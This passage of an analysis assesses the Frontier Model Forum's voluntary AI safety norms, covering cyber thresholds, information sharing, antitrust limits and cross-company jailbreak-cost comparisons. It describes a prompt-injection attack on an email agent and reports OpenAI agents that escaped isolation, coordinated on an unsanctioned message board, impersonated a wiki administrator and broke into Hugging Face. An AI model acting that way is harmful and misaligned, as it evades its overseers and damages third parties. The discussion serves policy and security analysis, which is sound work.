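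In Heron's case, outside testers find a jailbreak that gets past both the refusal training and the classifier. The developer fixes it, asks them to test again and then opens the model to verified researchers, with a wider release to follow if the safeguards hold. The other company has relied on its own staff and already released the same model to the public. A critic could use the reports to ask good questions about that decision, but could not point to a rule in them that the company had broken.

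### Applying the method to cyber attacks

Cyber risk is harder to separate from ordinary use because finding a software flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum identified two thresholds that most members' frameworks shared in some form: the ability to significantly help people with limited expertise, and the ability to carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

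A model could cross OpenAI's "high" threshold without crossing Amazon's because the two are worded differently. OpenAI's covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, even if it uses only known flaws. Amazon's requires the model to help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploiting them.

The report recommends using several kinds of evidence, since no single test is likely to be decisive. Models may have seen the solutions to public hacking challenges during training, and simulated networks often have no defenders. Companies also use different tests. Of the nine cyber benchmarks the Frontier Model Forum lists, members cited seven only once each, and none was common to all six companies. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* includes standardised evaluation protocols among its aims, but cyber evaluations are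 not yet standardised.

The report recommends layers of safeguards and discusses giving vetted defenders greater access. It leaves each company to choose which safeguards to combine and says that many of the measures need more research. Several companies' thresholds depend on how well protected the target is, but the Forum sees no agreement on what counts as "state of the art" security. That question has become more urgent because models have begun to find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities, as *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, reported in November 2026.

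### How closely members' frameworks match

In 2025, all six members had frameworks with the main features the Forum describes. This is weak evidence that they followed its advice, because the Forum drew much of that advice from their frameworks. In August 2024, before the Forum published its list of components, METR had already found capability thresholds and commitments to test for them in every policy it studied.

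Anthropic has since changed its framework considerably. The first version tied capability levels to safeguards the company would have to put in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the end of some requirements. Earlier versions had made it easy to think that Anthropic would pause unilaterally under some conditions, and the writer held the company responsible for that impression.

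This is hard to reconcile with the Forum's 2024 brief, which found a commitment to restrict development or deployment in every existing framework. Companies may have used similar wording without agreeing on whether the commitment still applied if competitors carried on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

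Anthropic is now more specific than the Forum about outside review. Its new policy has rules on how to choose reviewers, when reviews take place and what access reviewers get. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Influence on laws and standards

GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. There is no comparable evidence that lawmakers used the Forum's reports.

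In California, state policy work also influenced the Frontier Model Forum. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Singer and colleagues trace this approach to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came from a working group the state set up. The Forum lists that group's recommendations among the sources for its April 2025 report, along with NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models.

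The Frontier Model Forum has tried to influence NIST. According to its list of publications, it commented on NIST's misuse guidance in September 2024 and on the outline of a testing standard a year later. Those comments don't show that NIST changed anything in response.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers some of the same topics as the Forum's reports, and METR refers to the code in its comparison of company policies. But the shared ideas could have come directly from those policies, several of which are older than the reports.

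California could still require companies to be more precise. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks among the choices the state has to make as it implements SB 53. If the state asks for more detail, companies may have to say what they mean by "significant" uplift and which baseline they use.

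## The case for voluntary industry norms, and how it has been received

In June 2026 Meserole gave Congress his fullest public defence of how the Frontier Model Forum works. Meserole (2026) argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI capabilities follow a visible trend, so new ones should not come as a shock. He says that developers hold much of the knowledge needed to manage the risks, and that companies can adapt existing security practice instead of starting over. He also argues that developers need trusted channels to share what they know with one another, government and the public.

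Meserole's claims matter to the debate over whether voluntary practice should replace law, because voluntary norms only work if companies anticipate a danger and act on it without being forced to. He did not argue for replacing law, and the Forum's policy against lobbying would have made that argument awkward.

### The trend in capabilities

Meserole's main example was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests how well AI models fix problems in real software. Early in 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80%. Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection.

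He is right about the forecast, but progress towards it was uneven. During 2025 the best models' failure rate fell from about 40% to 20%. It then fell to 7% within a few months with Mythos, which Anthropic documented in April. That was close to what the forecast implied for the spring, but it would have surprised someone who judged only by the models then on sale.

SWE-bench Verified also measures software engineering rather than hacking, though a model that repairs code well is probably better at finding flaws in it. Meserole told the hearing that the models' ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities was also in line with forecasts from over a year earlier, but his written testimony gives forecast figures only for the benchmark and supports the claim about hacking with examples. In 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In spring 2025, researchers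 at the University of California, Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws with the models of the time, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer.

Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, gave a much larger number at the same hearing, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He said that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6% had fixes. These counts depend on how much code each team searched and how much it spent, so they can't establish a growth rate, but they do show that the direction was public knowledge. A bank or water company would also have needed to know the scale and timing, and Meserole gave no forecast figures for either.

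Even when average progress is steady, a developer may predict its next model's benchmark score well and still not know which dangerous tasks the model will be able to do. WGCU's *The challenges of ensuring 'Frontier' AI models are safe & beneficial to humans*, the page for a March 2025 radio interview with Meserole, notes that frontier models had done things their creators never envisioned.

### What developers know

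Meserole blames poor communication for policymakers' surprise at AI developments. He told the subcommittee that policymakers had been caught off guard three times in three or four years, first by ChatGPT, then by DeepSeek, and most recently by Mythos and GPT-5.5. He said none of these had surprised the experts.

Developers see a new model before anyone else, and only they can see how customers try to misuse it. But several of Meserole's own examples came from outside the companies, including the Berkeley study and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. He also praised the testing expertise of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said public-private partnerships are hard without it. His claim is therefore strongest for unreleased models and attempted misuse, because capable outsiders can learn a good deal about a model once it is public.

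In his December 2025 letter, Meserole wrote that collaboration among developers would become more essential as AI development accelerated. Faster development also gives companies less time to reach agreement, a problem he didn't address in the letter.

### Adapting existing security practice

Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices. He said companies already know how to restrict access, monitor systems and hire people to attack them. As an example, he cited a brief the Forum had published the day before on AI agents, which are systems that use a model and external tools to carry out tasks.

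The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* divides an agent into several layers: the model, the controls around it, the "harness" that manages its memory and planning, and the tools it can use. Conventional security works well for some of these layers. A sandbox, for example, is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, whatever the model does. The model and harness are harder to secure because they fail in unpredictable ways.

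The Forum illustrates this with an email agent. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by collecting sensitive emails and forwarding them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent can read untrusted messages, access private data and send messages out, so removing any one of these abilities blocks it. Giving a system no more access than its task requires is an old security principle, but an agent that can write only to approved addresses is less useful.

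The same brief describes agents as posing challenges that existing cybersecurity frameworks "were not designed to address", which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Meserole's claim. Familiar controls can limit the damage from an agent's misbehavior but don't prevent it from misbehaving. The Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard tests. It also warns that asking a person to approve each step may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through without reading. When many agents work in parallel, checking every output becomes impractical.

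### Sharing warnings

The Forum's clearest practical achievement is probably its information-sharing agreement of March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members and their lawyers spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
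- threats, such as evidence that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

The agreement is voluntary and initially covered only members. Recipients may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or safeguards. This should make companies more willing to share, since rivals aren't supposed to use the information to build better products.

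In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and safety protocols as well as jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum later said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

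The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains where this agreement fits among other arrangements. It separates three activities, and an attack in July 2026 shows the difference between them. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

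| Activity | What it involves | What it would mean in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings continually, usually before harm occurs | OpenAI warns other developers about how its agents communicated and got out |
| Incident reporting | A company formally notifies a public authority after a defined event | OpenAI notifies the responsible state or federal body |
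| Incident response | The company and others contain the damage and recover | OpenAI stops the agents and closes the gaps, while Hugging Face secures its systems |

No public source appears to show that OpenAI used the Frontier Model Forum's channel to warn the other members, but the exchanges are confidential, so it may have done so. In September 2026, the newest item on the Forum's news list was the February progress update. Hugging Face, the victim, is not a member, so under the original terms a warning sent through the channel would not have reached it.

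An earlier incident might have been a better test. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents taking over an old German-language wiki and using it as a message board. In May, some of them started impersonating one of its administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. The Forum thinks developers should share such warning signs voluntarily when they fall short of a reportable incident. If OpenAI knew before July, telling other developers could have prompted them to check whether their own agents were doing the same.

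Reporting to government was also under pressure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand the Hugging Face attack and prevent others. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned one official, Emil Michael, to establish incident reporting mechanisms, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

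The Forum wants legal reporting duties to be narrow and precise. It argues that companies would share less if voluntary sharing could trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but narrow duties also suit the companies that would have to report. Confidential sharing can help developers fix problems, but the public can't learn from it whether they did.

The attack is also relevant to Meserole's claim about security practice. Isolating a system under test is among the most familiar security controls. One possible lesson is that OpenAI should have applied it better, which would support Meserole. A less comfortable one is that large groups of capable agents can find gaps in isolation that would have been good enough for older software.

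### Antitrust law and the request for clarity

Members have gone less far on adversarial distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities through its outputs. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American ones, but now took four to six. He thought distillation was part of the reason but did not estimate how much it contributed. Foreign developers' own research could also have narrowed the gap.

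According to Hendrix's transcript, Meserole said the Forum had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. Members had not discussed how to counter it.

A hypothetical case shows why the law might treat sharing information differently from agreeing to act on it. A reseller buys access to three companies' models through hundreds of accounts, and each company sees only ordinary-looking traffic. If the companies shared what they saw, they could recognise a distillation campaign. If they then agreed to cut the reseller off, three competitors would be deciding together whom to serve, which raises antitrust concerns. They would also gain commercially, because distillation creates cheaper rivals.

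Each company can still act without an agreement with its competitors. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a proxy network in January 2026. More than 500 threat actors had been using it, partly for distillation. However, a company acting alone may miss a campaign spread across several providers.

Meserole's request for clearer antitrust guidance technically complies with the Forum's policy against lobbying. Federal lobbying disclosure law exempts public testimony to a congressional committee and replies to an agency's public request for comment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is such a reply, and in it the Forum welcomes the agency's plan for voluntary guidelines. When the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, asked whether antitrust law needed reform, Meserole answered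 that the law lacked clarity, but he did not ask for an exemption.

The request for clearer guidance still resembles lobbying in the ordinary sense, because such guidance could serve members' commercial interests as well as public safety. But members might learn from the guidance that they may not do what they want, which makes the request more modest than a call to change the law.

### Companies writing their own rules

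Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted rules with legal consequences and "no voluntary pledges as we've seen". She argued that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and praised an Illinois bill requiring outside audits of developers' safety practices.

The best reply is that someone with technical knowledge has to write the first draft. Developers' frameworks existed before California's SB 53 and gave lawmakers something concrete to require. But a company has little reason to include rules that would seriously constrain its own leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. It remained unclear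 which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that prominent members of the panel share the institute's concerns. This is reason for caution about the grades, which are matters of judgement, but less reason to doubt specific findings about what a published policy contains.

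### Lack of enforcement

Anthropic had given defenders early access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said another company might have released such a model to everyone or sold it to the highest bidder. Without mandatory vetting, he said, the country was "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would also behave well.

Meserole did not answer this directly. When Magaziner asked which agency should vet models, Meserole stressed the need for government expertise. Cable defended a voluntary approach, arguing that wide access helps defenders and that freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. This is a serious argument against long restrictions. But Magaziner replied that large banks had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws they hadn't known about, so even a short head start can be valuable. Cable's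 argument also does not show that the next developer will offer such a head start.

The record on pledges is worse for the voluntary approach. The Future of Life Institute found that four Forum members, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Norms depend on developers criticising those who drop them, but the companies best placed to object had made similar changes themselves.

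Supporters of voluntary norms can point to the effect of outside pressure. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's AI Safety Index was influencing discussions inside companies, though as the index's author he is not a neutral judge of its influence. Five of the nine companies it assessed completed its latest survey.

Since the hearing, government has moved towards the role Magaziner wanted. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest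 AI bills yet* that the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would let a new regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

### Companies outside the Forum

The safety index allows a rough comparison between members and non-members. The scores use the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

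| Company | Forum member | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | D- |

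Forum members average 2.07 in the Future of Life Institute's grades, and non-members average 0.64. The institute did not assess Amazon or Microsoft, the other two members. Membership may have helped, but the Forum admits only companies that already have safety practices, so a gap would exist even if joining changed nothing. Meta, a member, also scores closer to Z.ai, a non-member, than to Google DeepMind. The grades cover evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

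Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that customers can add their own safety controls, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The criticism of closed-door decisions also applies to the Forum. Mistral did not address the concern that a malicious user of an open model can leave the controls out.

The Forum's best response would be to bring in more companies. In February 2026 it planned to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Sharing warnings with other developers is easier than admitting them as full members, and more useful for reaching those that have done little so far.

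### Whether members' safeguards have converged

A July 2026 test gives more direct evidence of what members do in practice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in an area such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

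| Model | Developer | Forum member | Estimated cost to defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | None found below about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | No | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for cyber alone |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cost at least 45 times as much to defeat as Google's, and Google's result was much closer to xAI's. If Forum membership had produced a common standard of protection, Google's result should have been close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

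The comparison is limited partly because Google's model was older. Gemini 3.1 was already among the leading models at the start of 2026, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. The costs are also for an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker could probably find more weaknesses in some of the models. FAR.AI does not certify the two strongest models as secure.

Age is unlikely to explain the whole difference. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already used defences against it. Google had access to the Forum's 2025 report on safeguards and to the warnings that Forum members share. More recent models also differ. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, a single jailbreak attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon as against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If one company's model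 refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another's, so the strongest members' safeguards offer limited protection while a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is available.
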